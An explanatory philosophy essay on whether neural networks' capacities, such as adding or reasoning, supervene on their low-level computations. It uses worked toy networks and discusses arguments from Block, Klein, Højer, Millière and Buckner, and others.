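# Do the Cognitive Capacities of Neural Networks Supervene on Their Low-Level Computations?

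## What supervenience, capacities and levels mean for a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Designers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the operations, and a training procedure sets the weights, which are the numbers the program multiplies by. The large language models behind chatbots are neural networks that receive text as lists of numbers and compute a score for every fragment of text that might come next. People also say that these models can add, translate, plan or reason, and such abilities are called cognitive capacities. Philosophers say that capacities supervene on low-level computations if two networks cannot differ in what they are able to do without also differing somewhere in their arithmetic.

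A model with the capacity to add two numbers answers 12 to "7 + 5" and gives the right sum for other pairs as well. To produce the 12, the machine multiplies many lists of numbers by matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. No single one of these multiplications amounts to adding 7 and 5, and some critics infer that a system doing "only matrix multiplication" cannot reason at all. The question is whether the low-level facts together determine that the model can add, and if so, which of those facts determine it.

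### How a layer computes

A network consists of layers. A simple layer multiplies a row of numbers x by a weight matrix W, then applies a non-linear step to each result. One common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, h = ReLU(xW). The numbers in h are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with every input. Each column of W belongs to one unit of the layer and produces one activation.

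When adding written numbers column by column, we carry a 1 to the next column if two digits sum to ten or more. Two hidden units and an output unit are enough to compute this carry. Let the input be x = (a, b, 1), where a and b are the digits and the constant 1 lets a unit subtract a fixed amount. The first hidden unit has weights (1, 1, −9) and the second has weights (1, 1, −10), so before the ReLU they compute a + b − 9 and a + b − 10. The output unit has weights (1, −1), so it subtracts the second activation from the first.

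| Digits | xW | h = ReLU(xW) | Output | Output without ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | (−2, −3) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 7 and 5 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | 1 | 1 |

With the ReLU, the network outputs the carry, but without it the output is 1 for every pair of digits, because a + b − 9 always exceeds a + b − 10 by one. More generally, if a second layer multiplies the result of the first by a matrix V with no ReLU in between, then (xW)V = x(WV), and WV is a single matrix. Even a hundred such layers are therefore equivalent to one matrix product, which can only output weighted sums of its inputs. A carry is not a weighted sum of the digits, because it stays at 0 while a + b rises from 0 to 9 and then jumps to 1 at 10. Two networks can thus contain the same matrices and differ in whether they compute carries, so a description that lists only the matrix products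 omits something the capacity depends on.

### Supervenience

A set of properties A supervenes on a set of properties B, called the base, when two things cannot differ in their A-properties without differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco painting molecule for molecule. Her copy must have the original's shape, weight and arrangement of colours, since these supervene on the molecules. But El Greco did not paint the copy, so the property of having been painted by him does not supervene on the molecules.

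The "cannot" in a supervenience claim can be stronger or weaker. Two perfect spheres cannot differ in surface area without differing in volume, whatever the laws of nature. Two metals cannot differ in electrical conductivity without differing in thermal conductivity, but only because of a physical law that might have been different. Both strengths matter for a neural network. The output follows from the weights and the input by arithmetic, but whether a particular chip carries out that arithmetic depends on physics and on the chip not being broken.

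Philosophers also distinguish versions of supervenience by what they compare. Weak individual supervenience, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Appendix*, requires only that individuals in the same possible world that match in B also match in A. This would permit one possible world where every network with certain weights can add and another where no network with those weights can. The claim that the weights fix a capacity is stronger because it also compares networks across possible worlds.

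*Levels of Description and Levels of Reality* (List, 2022) describes supervenience as a function from lower-level states to higher-level states. Each complete lower-level state maps to exactly one higher-level state, and every higher-level state has at least one lower-level state that maps to it. Several lower-level states may map to the same higher-level state, but List's definition doesn't require this.

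For networks, the mapping is many-to-one. Swapping the two units of the carry network, along with their output weights, changes the matrix W but not the carries. Doubling every weight of the first unit and halving its output weight also leaves the output unchanged. When different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property, the property is multiply realised. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives multiple realisability as a main reason for talking about supervenience. Mental and economic properties seemed to depend on physical ones without being identical to any of them, and philosophers wanted a relation that allowed for this.

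Some properties of a thing supervene only on a base that includes facts outside it. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, gives the example of a dollar bill. The shapes on the bill supervene locally, on the arrangement of ink on that piece of paper. Being a dollar supervenes only globally, on a larger set of facts that includes who printed the bill and where, because a counterfeit could have the same ink in the same places. Whether the carry network's answer is correct also depends on outside facts. If its users switch to base eight, the correct carry for the digits 3 and 5 becomes 1, since eight is written "10", but the network still outputs 0. Its answer is now wrong, though its weights and activations have not changed. The supervenience base for correctness therefore includes the users' numerals. It can be local only if the capacity is defined to include the convention, as in "the network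 can compute carries in base ten". Similarly, the harness, which is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools, must either be part of the supervenience base or be held fixed in the statement of the capacity.

Bennett gives several reasons to doubt that supervenience amounts to determination. Everything supervenes on itself, but nothing determines itself. Supervenience can also run in both directions. A circle's area supervenes on its radius and its radius on its area, yet they cannot each determine the other. Finally, necessary truths supervene trivially on everything. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt today, because the sum could never be different. This last point is easy to miss when a network does arithmetic. The fact that 7 + 5 = 12 supervenes on the network's weights, as it does on anything else, but the fact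 that the network answers 12 is contingent, and only contingent facts of that sort are at issue.

A supervenience claim does not explain anything by itself. Bennett quotes Simon Blackburn's 1984 remark that the interesting thing is why a supervenience relation holds. For example, the fact that two networks with identical weights and inputs give identical outputs is a constraint, but it does not show how either network adds.

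A higher-level fact can also supervene on a base in which no single fact guarantees it. In an example from the Stanford entry on supervenience, the base contains only the properties P and Q. The conjunction "P and Q" supervenes on that base, though neither property alone entails it. Similarly, neither of the two units' activations in the carry network is the carry by itself, so failing to find addition in any one unit is no evidence that the capacity doesn't supervene on the units.

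List also argues that supervenience does not imply reducibility, where reducing one level to another means translating its sentences into the other's language. Suppose that infinitely many lower-level states are possible. These states form uncountably many sets, but a language has only countably many sentences, so almost no set has a sentence that picks it out. The states that realise a given higher-level property would therefore form a describable set only in special cases. The assumption of infinitely many states is false for a network on a digital computer, whose weights take finitely many values, so a complete list of the weight settings that let the network add exists in principle. But a model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, and the list would be useless without a much shorter description of what the successful settings have in common.

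### Capacities

The other half of the question is what it means to be able to add. Cummins (1975) says in *Functional Analysis* that to attribute a disposition to an object is to say that its behaviour follows a lawlike regularity, for example that it would dissolve if put in water or shatter if struck. The regularity is particular to objects of that kind and holds because of some special fact about them, so the disposition needs explaining.

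Cummins describes two ways of explaining a disposition. One is to apply a general law, as when Archimedes' principle explains why objects that weigh less than the water they displace rise. The other is to break the disposition down into simpler dispositions and show how they combine. Cummins thinks it natural to speak of capacities in these cases. An assembly line can produce its product because each station can do one task and the tasks follow one another in a certain order. The carry network can be explained in the same way. It can compute carries because its parts can multiply by fixed weights, sum, cut off at zero and subtract, and because they are connected in the right way.

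Cummins argues that an analysis of this kind is worth more the simpler the component capacities are, the more they differ in type from the capacity being analysed, and the more complex the organisation that joins them. His example is the step from storing ones and zeros to solving logic problems. He also draws a consequence for multiple realisation, which is that as the organisation explains more, the physical facts about the components become less special to the system. It is then plausible that a person and a machine solve a problem for much the same reason, whereas a bell and a synthesiser that make similar sounds have little in common that would explain both sounds.

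Cummins wrote about organisms and machines in general. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin argue that a single success is little evidence that a language model has a capability. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws each piece of its output at random. UNIFORM has a minute chance of producing any correct answer a real model has ever given, but it has hardly any abilities. Reliability over a range of questions is therefore part of what people mean by a capacity. Failure can also mislead, because a system may have a capacity and still perform poorly. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may get it wrong in bad light, and a language model may fail with one wording of a prompt and succeed with another.

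Harding and Sharadin argue that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try", a word they use without assuming that models are agents. They think practitioners use a roughly different standard, on which a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it does it reliably. They reject this standard because a reliable success can still be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

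This definition constrains the inner process less than one might expect. Harding and Sharadin grant that someone who had memorised every Ming vase, or who followed a rule of thumb that happened to work for all vases, could fairly count as able to detect forgeries by that means. By the same reasoning, a model that stored the sums of all hundred pairs of digits would be able to add single digits. On this view, a success is coincidental if it would disappear with other inputs or in other circumstances, and an odd inner method does not by itself disqualify it. Harding and Sharadin do allow an evaluator to include a requirement on internal states in the test, such as that the model represent a certain property of the input. An evaluator who does so has placed the supervenience base somewhere below input and output by definition, before any experiment.

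Machine-learning papers, which mostly use the term "capability", have since moved towards similar definitions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share the same structured conditions. It treats a single failed item as an observation that still needs diagnosis, since an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer may have caused the failure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a given task. The task is out of reach if this probability is below a vanishingly small bound ε, and the model counts as reliably capable of it if the probability is at least δ. The threshold δ excludes lucky guesses, as the paper intends, but any definition based on one question at a time can still mistake a coincidentally correct answer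 for a capability. For example, a model instructed to output 57 solves 23 + 34 with a probability close to one.

These accounts agree enough to support a working definition of a capacity as a disposition to succeed at a kind of task under stated conditions. A single success is at most evidence of a capacity.

### Levels and the minimal base

Calling a computation "low-level" assumes a scale of descriptions. The best known in cognitive science comes from David Marr's *Vision* (1982), and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Marr's computational level, despite its name, covers only what a system does. An adder, for example, takes two numbers and gives their sum. The algorithmic level covers the procedure, such as adding columns and carrying, or looking the answer up in a table. The implementation level covers the physical thing that carries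 out the procedure, such as a chip, a set of gears or a person with a pencil.

Chandaria and colleagues make this list more exact by treating each level as a coarse-graining of the one beneath. To coarse-grain is to group detailed states that are alike in some respect and then describe only the groups. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the position and speed of every molecule. One map takes each implementation state to the algorithmic state it realises, and another takes each algorithmic state to the function it computes. Because each map assigns exactly one higher-level state to each lower-level state, the higher levels supervene on the lower ones. Multiple realisation also follows wherever a group has more than one member. They caution that this is a modest kind of multiple realisation, which does not imply that a capacity could exist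 in any material.

They also call supervenience asymmetric. This is true between levels that differ in grain, where many algorithms compute the same function, but Bennett's circle shows that supervenience is not asymmetric in general.

A matrix product has no obvious place among Marr's three levels. A description of a network's weights and activations omits the hardware but is far more detailed than an algorithm such as "add the columns and carry". Chandaria and colleagues allow further levels, and for their own purposes they split the implementation level into three. For a network, a useful scale starts with the electronic states of the hardware, followed by the weights and activations. The next level is the mechanistic organisation, which consists of the network's parts, what each does, and how they connect to produce a behaviour. The functional organisation is coarser and describes the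 pattern of causal roles among internal states without specifying what fills those roles. To show that a network has a particular functional organisation, researchers often use causal abstraction, which maps the network to a simpler algorithm such that interventions on the two have matching effects. The highest level is the function from inputs to outputs alone.

Writers easily conflate these grains. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model by its parameters and architecture, "in other words, by the function they compute". But exchanging the two units of the carry network changes its parameters without changing the function it computes, so the result is a different model if we go by parameters and the same model if we go by function.

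Chandaria and colleagues built their framework to assess whether AI systems could be conscious. They call a level critical for consciousness if it is the coarsest one that retains the structure relevant to consciousness. Any coarser description groups together systems that differ in whether they are conscious, and any finer one includes distinctions that don't affect whether a system is conscious. A capacity's minimal base can be defined in the same way, as the coarsest description of a system that still fixes whether it has the capacity. Chandaria and colleagues use addition as a contrast case. A simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, and they conclude that a calculator's ability to add depends only on the algorithmic and computational levels. That is hard to dispute for a device designed to add. But nobody chose the algorithm a trained network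 uses, so researchers have to find out which level its ability to add depends on.

The definition must be restricted to descriptions that can be stated without mentioning the capacity, such as descriptions of weights, circuits or algorithms. Otherwise, the coarsest description that fixes whether a system can add is the one that sorts all systems into those that can add and those that cannot. That answer is uninformative because it follows from the reflexivity of supervenience alone. Chandaria and colleagues apply a filter with a similar effect. They admit a level only if, according to some serious theory, consciousness occurs at that level and the features used in that theory cannot be expressed at the next coarser level.

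A capacity may not have a single minimal base. Chandaria and colleagues call the single critical level an idealisation, because the conditions for consciousness may be spread over several levels. List points out that levels in general form only a partial order. For example, biology and geology are both coarser than physics, but neither is coarser than the other. Similarly, two descriptions of a network could each be enough to determine a capacity, even if each leaves out details that the other includes.

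If two systems match in a candidate base but differ in the capacity, the base does not fix the capacity, so it must leave out something the capacity depends on. If they share the capacity but differ in the base, the base may well fix the capacity while containing more detail than it needs to. The carry network gives an example of each. Removing the ReLU destroys the capacity without changing the matrices, so the matrices alone do not fix it. Swapping the two units changes the matrices but preserves the capacity, so the exact weights include more detail than necessary.

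## Arguments and thought experiments about what fixes a capacity

People who doubt that language models reason often say that a model only multiplies matrices. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To produce an answer, a language model does nothing but multiply matrices.
2. Multiplying matrices is not reasoning.
3. Therefore, a language model does not reason.

The first premise leaves out the non-linear steps that language models also contain, just as the carry network needed its ReLU. We can add "and apply a few simple non-linear steps" to both premises without changing the argument much. The second premise is ambiguous. If it means that no single multiplication is an act of reasoning, it is true but implies nothing about billions of multiplications in a particular arrangement. If it means that no arrangement of such operations ever amounts to reasoning, the argument is valid, but the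 premise is now a claim about every possible network, and anyone who offers no support for it has assumed the conclusion.

Moving from the parts to the whole is a mistake because the behaviour of a whole does not, in general, supervene on the behaviour of its parts taken singly. The first hidden unit of the carry network computes ReLU(a + b − 9). If we delete the second hidden unit, the first still produces the same activation for the same digits, but the network no longer computes carries, since its output for 7 and 5 is now 3 instead of 1. Whether the network computes carries supervenes on the parts and their connections taken together.

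Capacities depend on how a system's parts are organised. If we exchange the carry network's two output weights, it still uses the same numbers and operations, but its output for 7 and 5 becomes −1. Some other properties stay the same under any rearrangement, such as the mass of a heap of sand or the number of multiplications a network performs.

### Three candidate bases

The phrase "low-level computations" can refer to at least three sets of facts. The smallest set covers only the architecture's operations and their order, without the values of the weights. A model with random weights at the start of training shares these facts with the finished model. A larger set adds the value of each weight. The largest set covers the whole running system, adding the hardware, the rule the software uses to pick the next piece of text from the model's scores, and the harness.

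The capacity to compute carries does not supervene on the kind of operation a network performs. Suppose we keep the carry network's architecture but change the constants −9 and −10 to −7 and −8. The output is now 1 whenever the digits sum to 8 or more, so the network computes carries in base eight. If we instead set both output weights to zero, the network outputs 0 for every pair of digits and computes no carries. All these networks perform the same operations in the same order, yet they differ in capacity. Similarly, a trained language model and its random starting point multiply matrices of the same sizes, but only the trained model can continue a sentence in French.

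The arranged weights may also be too small a base to fix a capacity. A network without a ReLU can output the sum a + b, which is not the carry. If we embed it in a program that prints 1 when the output exceeds 9.5 and 0 otherwise, the program as a whole computes carries. The weights are the same in both cases, so they fix the capacity only if we also specify what happens to the output.

The "only matrix multiplication" argument is based solely on the kind of operation a model performs, without reference to its weights or surrounding software. People can therefore use it without examining any model, but it cannot explain differences between models. It applies equally to a randomly initialised model and a trained one, although even sceptics agree that the trained model can do things the other cannot.

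A sceptic could answer that the two networks differ in fluency or test scores but not in reasoning, because no network reasons at all. This answer is consistent. Proving that reasoning does not supervene on the kind of operation would require a network that both sides agree can reason, and there is none while the capacity is disputed. But the sceptic now needs an argument that no choice of weights could make a network of this kind reason.

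### Whether the kind of operation can rule a capacity out

Let C(A, W) mean that a network with architecture A and weights W has a certain capacity. The capacity supervenes on the architecture alone only if, for each A, C(A, W) is true for every W or false for every W. If networks with the same architecture have the capacity with some weights and lack it with others, the capacity does not supervene on the architecture alone. Even then, there may be other architectures for which C(A, W) is false for every W, and for those the kind of operation is enough to rule the capacity out.

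Networks without non-linear steps, for example, can only output weighted sums of their inputs, so no choice of weights lets them compute carries. Here the kind of operation is enough to show that a capacity is missing, because the argument covers every setting of the weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) note in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that complexity theory gives similar bounds for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, though some of these bounds depend on how the model generates its answer.

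*What do Language Models Model?* (Klein, 2025) also argues from properties that transformers have regardless of their weights. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each one. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Each layer takes them as input and adds its results to them. In a step called attention, a layer updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens.

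Klein begins with transformers in which information from every token can reach every other. Shuffling the input to such a transformer T shuffles the output in the same way, so T(PX) = P T(X), where X is the input, with one row per token, and P is a matrix that shuffles rows. Klein calls this permutation invariance. Without position information, the transformer would treat "cats eat fish" and "fish eat cats" alike, so designers add a code for each token's position to its vector. The vectors then record the order of the words, but they are stored in no order, which Klein compares to Scrabble tiles in a bag.

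Transformers that generate text usually have a mask that prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones. This gives them a property Klein calls substring invariance. If X[n] stands for the first n rows of X, then T(X[n]) ≈ T(X)[n], so the vectors for the first four words of a sentence are the same whether or not more words follow.

Klein draws a conclusion from these invariances about format, which is how a system structures information, regardless of what the information is about. A set has no order, a list has a single order, and a tree or graph can hold more complicated relations. Klein believes cognitive science has shown that people need formats richer than a list to process language, and argues that a transformer's residual stream is at most a list. The word "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod", but a noun in "To fish, you are a giant". Only the later words determine which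 it is, and substring invariance prevents them from changing anything stored at "fish". Klein concludes that transformers do not process language in the way people do.

The invariances do not rule out the capacity to tell the noun from the verb, although they hold for every setting of the weights and so are the right kind of basis for ruling a capacity out. The model chooses its next word from the vector of the last token, and that vector can draw on all the earlier ones. The vector at "giant" could therefore record that "fish" was a noun, even though the vector at "fish" can no longer change. Klein grants that one could build a tree this way if each position carried the structure of everything before it, but he sees no obvious mechanism in transformers for doing so. He admits that the argument is not conclusive. In a note of August 2025, he adds that he is not entirely happy with this version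 of the paper, though he stands by the general argument.

Even if Klein is right about format, his argument would rule out a capacity only if that capacity were defined as requiring the human format. A pocket calculator and a person with a pencil can both add, although they store the digits quite differently. Klein himself accepts that transformers represent facts about linguistic structure, and suggests that they have learned to use language by very different means from ours.

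In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) gives a different argument for a sceptical conclusion. Højer summarises the usual definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically to make an inference. Højer then describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule κ that assigns to each context x of up to some maximum length a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token.

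Højer specifies two conditions that a logical kernel κ would meet. If t rewords a context x without changing its logic, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should be at most a small ε. If y follows from x by a rule of inference, κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ, for a small δ. We can apply the same conditions to addition. A model that gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.9 after "7 + 5" and 0.7 after "5 + 7" has an ε of at least 0.2 and a δ of at least 0.3. Training adjusts the weights to fit the predicted probabilities to the training text, and enforces neither condition. Højer therefore attributes any apparent logic to regularities in the data, and would replace "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense.

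This argument does not depend on matrix multiplication, but the description it uses, a Markov kernel, is just as easy to satisfy. Any system that takes a bounded text and returns tokens with fixed probabilities is a Markov kernel, including a theorem prover that gives every valid conclusion a probability of 1. The case against reasoning must therefore rest on the lack of a guarantee, but a capacity, understood as a disposition to succeed under stated conditions, does not require one. If ε and δ are small over a wide range of problems, the model reliably succeeds at them, even though nothing in its training objective ensured that it would.

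Human reasoning isn't guaranteed to be correct either. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Moses illusion in *Deflating Deflationism*. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. We don't conclude from such slips that people cannot reason, so isolated slips are weak evidence that models cannot. Failure whenever the wording changes would be stronger evidence, and Højer's two quantities would be a good way to detect it.

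Højer could still insist that reasoning requires an explicit internal logical mechanism, however often a system gets the right answer. The kernel describes only inputs and outputs, so we cannot use it to determine whether the model has such a mechanism.

### The redescription fallacy and its limits

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a system lacks a cognitive capacity because its operations can be described in simpler, non-mental terms. They compare it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They say such an argument is valid only with evidence that a system of that kind inherently cannot have the capacity. In the notation above, this means showing that C(A, W) is false for every W.

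Klein, who also wants to avoid the fallacy, points out that computers do linear algebra using logic gates. If a lower-level description ruled out a higher-level one, computers would not be multiplying matrices either, and the sceptic's first premise would be false.

A related slogan is that a language model "only predicts the next token". Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, objects that this underestimates the models, even though engineers do train them on next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner argue in their later survey that the slogan leaves out the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and that the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. Grzankowski and colleagues add that predicting the next token is not one task. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is doing arithmetic, and completing "All men are mortal,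 Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is drawing a logical conclusion. A model may fail to learn either task from its examples, but the training objective gives no reason to think it must fail.

Some sceptics make the weaker claim that, although a model might reason, we don't need to suppose that it does, because the arithmetic already explains every output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and the low-level one is better. The two do not obviously compete. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by citing nerve signals or thirst, and most people accept both. Some philosophers do think that physical causes leave no causal role for mental ones, but their argument applies to brains as much as to networks, so anyone who uses it only against networks needs to explain the difference.

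Simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equal. Sceptics may consider the low-level explanation better because it is simpler, but "it multiplied matrices" would explain any output. Suppose that a model passes a Sally-Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. If the model can keep track of beliefs, it should also pass other tests about beliefs, whereas if it has only matched surface patterns, it should fail when small details of the story change. Matrix multiplication is compatible with both hypotheses, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

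Other sceptics say that models lack something that a capacity requires. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no basis in communicative intent because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Such an argument could succeed, but the sceptic has to show both that the capacity has this requirement and that models do not meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues find it plausible that models learn to represent people's intentions, especially when developers train them on human preferences.

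These replies do not show that any model can reason. Most settings of a network's weights produce nothing useful, just as most ways of connecting hammers and strings produce no harmony. Grzankowski and colleagues say only that the usual debunking explanations do not rule out that a capacity supervenes on mechanistic or functional-organisational facts. Millière and Buckner want experiments on trained models to settle the matter. Their test is whether a network's operations can implement the same processes or algorithms as the mind. This is a stricter standard than reliable success, since a network could fail it and still be able to add.

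### The right behaviour with the wrong organisation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If he is right, behaviour alone does not fix whether a system is intelligent, because two systems could match in everything they do and would do and still differ in intelligence.

Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. After each remark from its partner, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It can converse as well as a person for an hour. According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers broadly agree that the machine, which they call Blockhead, is not intelligent. If that is right, intelligence does not supervene on the function from inputs to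 outputs.

Some critics of Block think the machine's behaviour is itself defective, since it only repeats what its programmers told it to say. Whether or not they are right, Block's example does not extend to every capacity. The machine can hold an hour's conversation, if this means only that it would reliably do so. Harding and Sharadin similarly allow that someone who has memorised every Ming vase can detect forgeries. But "intelligent", unlike "can converse for an hour", seems to imply something about how a system arrives at its answers. "Reason" probably does too, and "add" can be used with or without that implication. So the minimal base for a capacity depends partly on what we mean by the word for it.

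A smaller lookup table that stores the carry for each of the hundred pairs of digits would give the same outputs as the carry network, despite being organised differently. Changing the network's two constants to −7 and −8 alters its answers for all 19 pairs that sum to 8 or 9, while producing the same effect in the table would require editing 19 separate entries. Systems that agree on every input can therefore respond differently to internal changes, and researchers can use such changes to tell them apart.

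A model's size can also rule out a lookup table. There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit strings, and a model with seven billion 16-bit weights has only 112 billion bits of storage. A table with an entry for each pair would need almost a billion times as many entries as the model has bits. If such a model reliably adds arbitrary ten-digit numbers, it must be using a more compact procedure.

Millière and Buckner's 2024 paper proposes treating the claim that a language model is a Blockhead as a null hypothesis, to be rejected only on evidence. Their 2026 survey rejects the literal form of the claim, because models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. They also describe a more moderate sceptical view, on which models interpolate, succeeding on problems that resemble their training examples and becoming unreliable elsewhere. This view allows that models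 give new answers and are useful, but holds that they succeed only under narrow conditions, whose limits can be checked by testing models on unfamiliar problems.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats the dispute as a question about algorithms. A model might rely on memorisation and probabilistic table lookup, or it might process representations, which are internal states that stand in for features of its input or of the world. Yetman says a system represents a feature if one of its states carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who can only use it to mop up spilled milk is not exploiting that information.

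In the carry network, the hidden activations for 7 and 5 are (3, 2). These activations carry information about how far the sum exceeds 9, and the output unit uses this information. A lookup table of carries need not contain any state that stands for the sum. Yetman argues that representations drive language models' behaviour in at least some cases, which is compatible with memorisation driving it in others.

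### The same organisation in different surroundings

Block's machine keeps a person's behaviour but changes the organisation behind it. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment keeps both and changes the surroundings. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes Twin Earth as just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people in both places use the word "water" in the same way and draw the same inferences from it. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

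The comparison is slightly inexact for people, because human bodies contain water, but it can be exact for neural networks. Suppose engineers on both planets train the same architecture, with the same random starting weights, on letter-for-letter identical texts written before the discovery of chemistry. The trained models have identical weights and compute identical activations for every prompt. If a model's words refer to what its training texts were about, "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, so the word's reference would not supervene on the weights and activations.

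Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment changes a system's history while keeping its physical makeup the same. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of Davidson, which walks and talks as he did. Davidson held that the creature's words would not mean what his did, because it had never learned them in connection with anything. A random number generator could, in principle, produce the weights of a trained language model in the same way. The resulting network would give the same answers as the trained model, but it would not have learned any of its words.

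Externalism is the view that reference depends on such outside facts. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains Saul Kripke's version, on which speakers can use "zebra" to talk about zebras because those speakers belong to a chain of communication that began with zebras. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models to answer the objection that models receive only strings of symbols, and that no arrangement of symbols determines what the symbols refer to.

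Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student, Luke, whose only source on the mathematician Peano is the false sentence that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, even though his one belief about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing about anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training texts have histories of this kind too, whether or not the model can access them. Whether the model's words refer depends on whether it counts as a member of the linguistic community. They think its ordinary way of conversing supports counting it as a member, but they do not claim to have proved that its words refer.

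The main difficulty is that Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Koch argues that a language model's design serves the same function as such an intention, because it ensures that the model continues past usage. Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition can be enough. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that models also seem to introduce new names, for instance for parts of a picture they have just drawn in text characters. Such a name has no earlier usage for the model to inherit, so inheritance alone can't explain what the name refers to.

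History may matter for internal states as well as for words. According to Millière and Buckner, many theories hold that a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, which requires the state to have a function. Training can give a state a function by selecting it for what it does. The network made by chance was never trained, so on these theories its states would not be about anything. Researchers could still decode the same information from its activations as from the trained network's, and get the same results by intervening on them. Experiments on the network as it is now therefore cannot detect this difference.

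One reply is that these arguments don't apply to a capacity defined more narrowly, by the strings a model produces and the inferences it draws. Surroundings and history make no difference to such a capacity, provided that the model runs in the same way. The models on Earth and Twin Earth both continue "water is a" with "liquid" and answer "7 + 5" with "12", and so does the chance-made copy. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves note that people on the two planets associate the same inferences with "water".

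A critic might respond that producing the string "12" isn't adding unless the string refers to a number. On that definition, whether a model can add depends on its history or its users as well as its weights. But the definition does not help the "only matrix multiplication" argument, because if reference depends on facts outside the network, inspecting the network's arithmetic cannot show that its words fail to refer.

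## Proofs and small networks worked by hand

We can calculate what goes on inside a network of about a dozen units, whereas thought experiments such as Block's machine stipulate it, so some questions about what fixes a capacity have exact answers in such a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network of this size that does a task psychologists have given to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons. The network is given two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two circles followed by two stars, because the objects match in both pairs, and for a circle and a square followed by a star and a cross, because the objects differ in both pairs. The answer is "no" for two circles followed by a star and a cross.

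### A network of three gates

One algorithm for this task uses three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The four objects are represented by binary digits a₁ to a₄. Gate B₁ compares a₁ with a₂, gate B₂ compares a₃ with a₄, and gate C compares the outputs of B₁ and B₂.

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output unit Y. Every layer multiplies by a weight matrix and applies a ReLU. Written out unit by unit, the layers compute the following:

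| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
| First hidden layer | H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃) |
| Second hidden layer | K₁ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄), K₂ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂), K₃ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂), K₄ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄) |
| Output | Y = ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄) |

The network's answer is 1 ("yes") if Y is zero and 0 ("no") if Y is positive.

For the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first matrix product is (−1, 1, 0, 0), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1, 0, 0). The second product is (1, −1, 1, 0), which becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) after the ReLU. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network's answer is 0. The circuit of gates gives the same answer. Its first pair differs and its second pair matches, so B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1 and C = 0.

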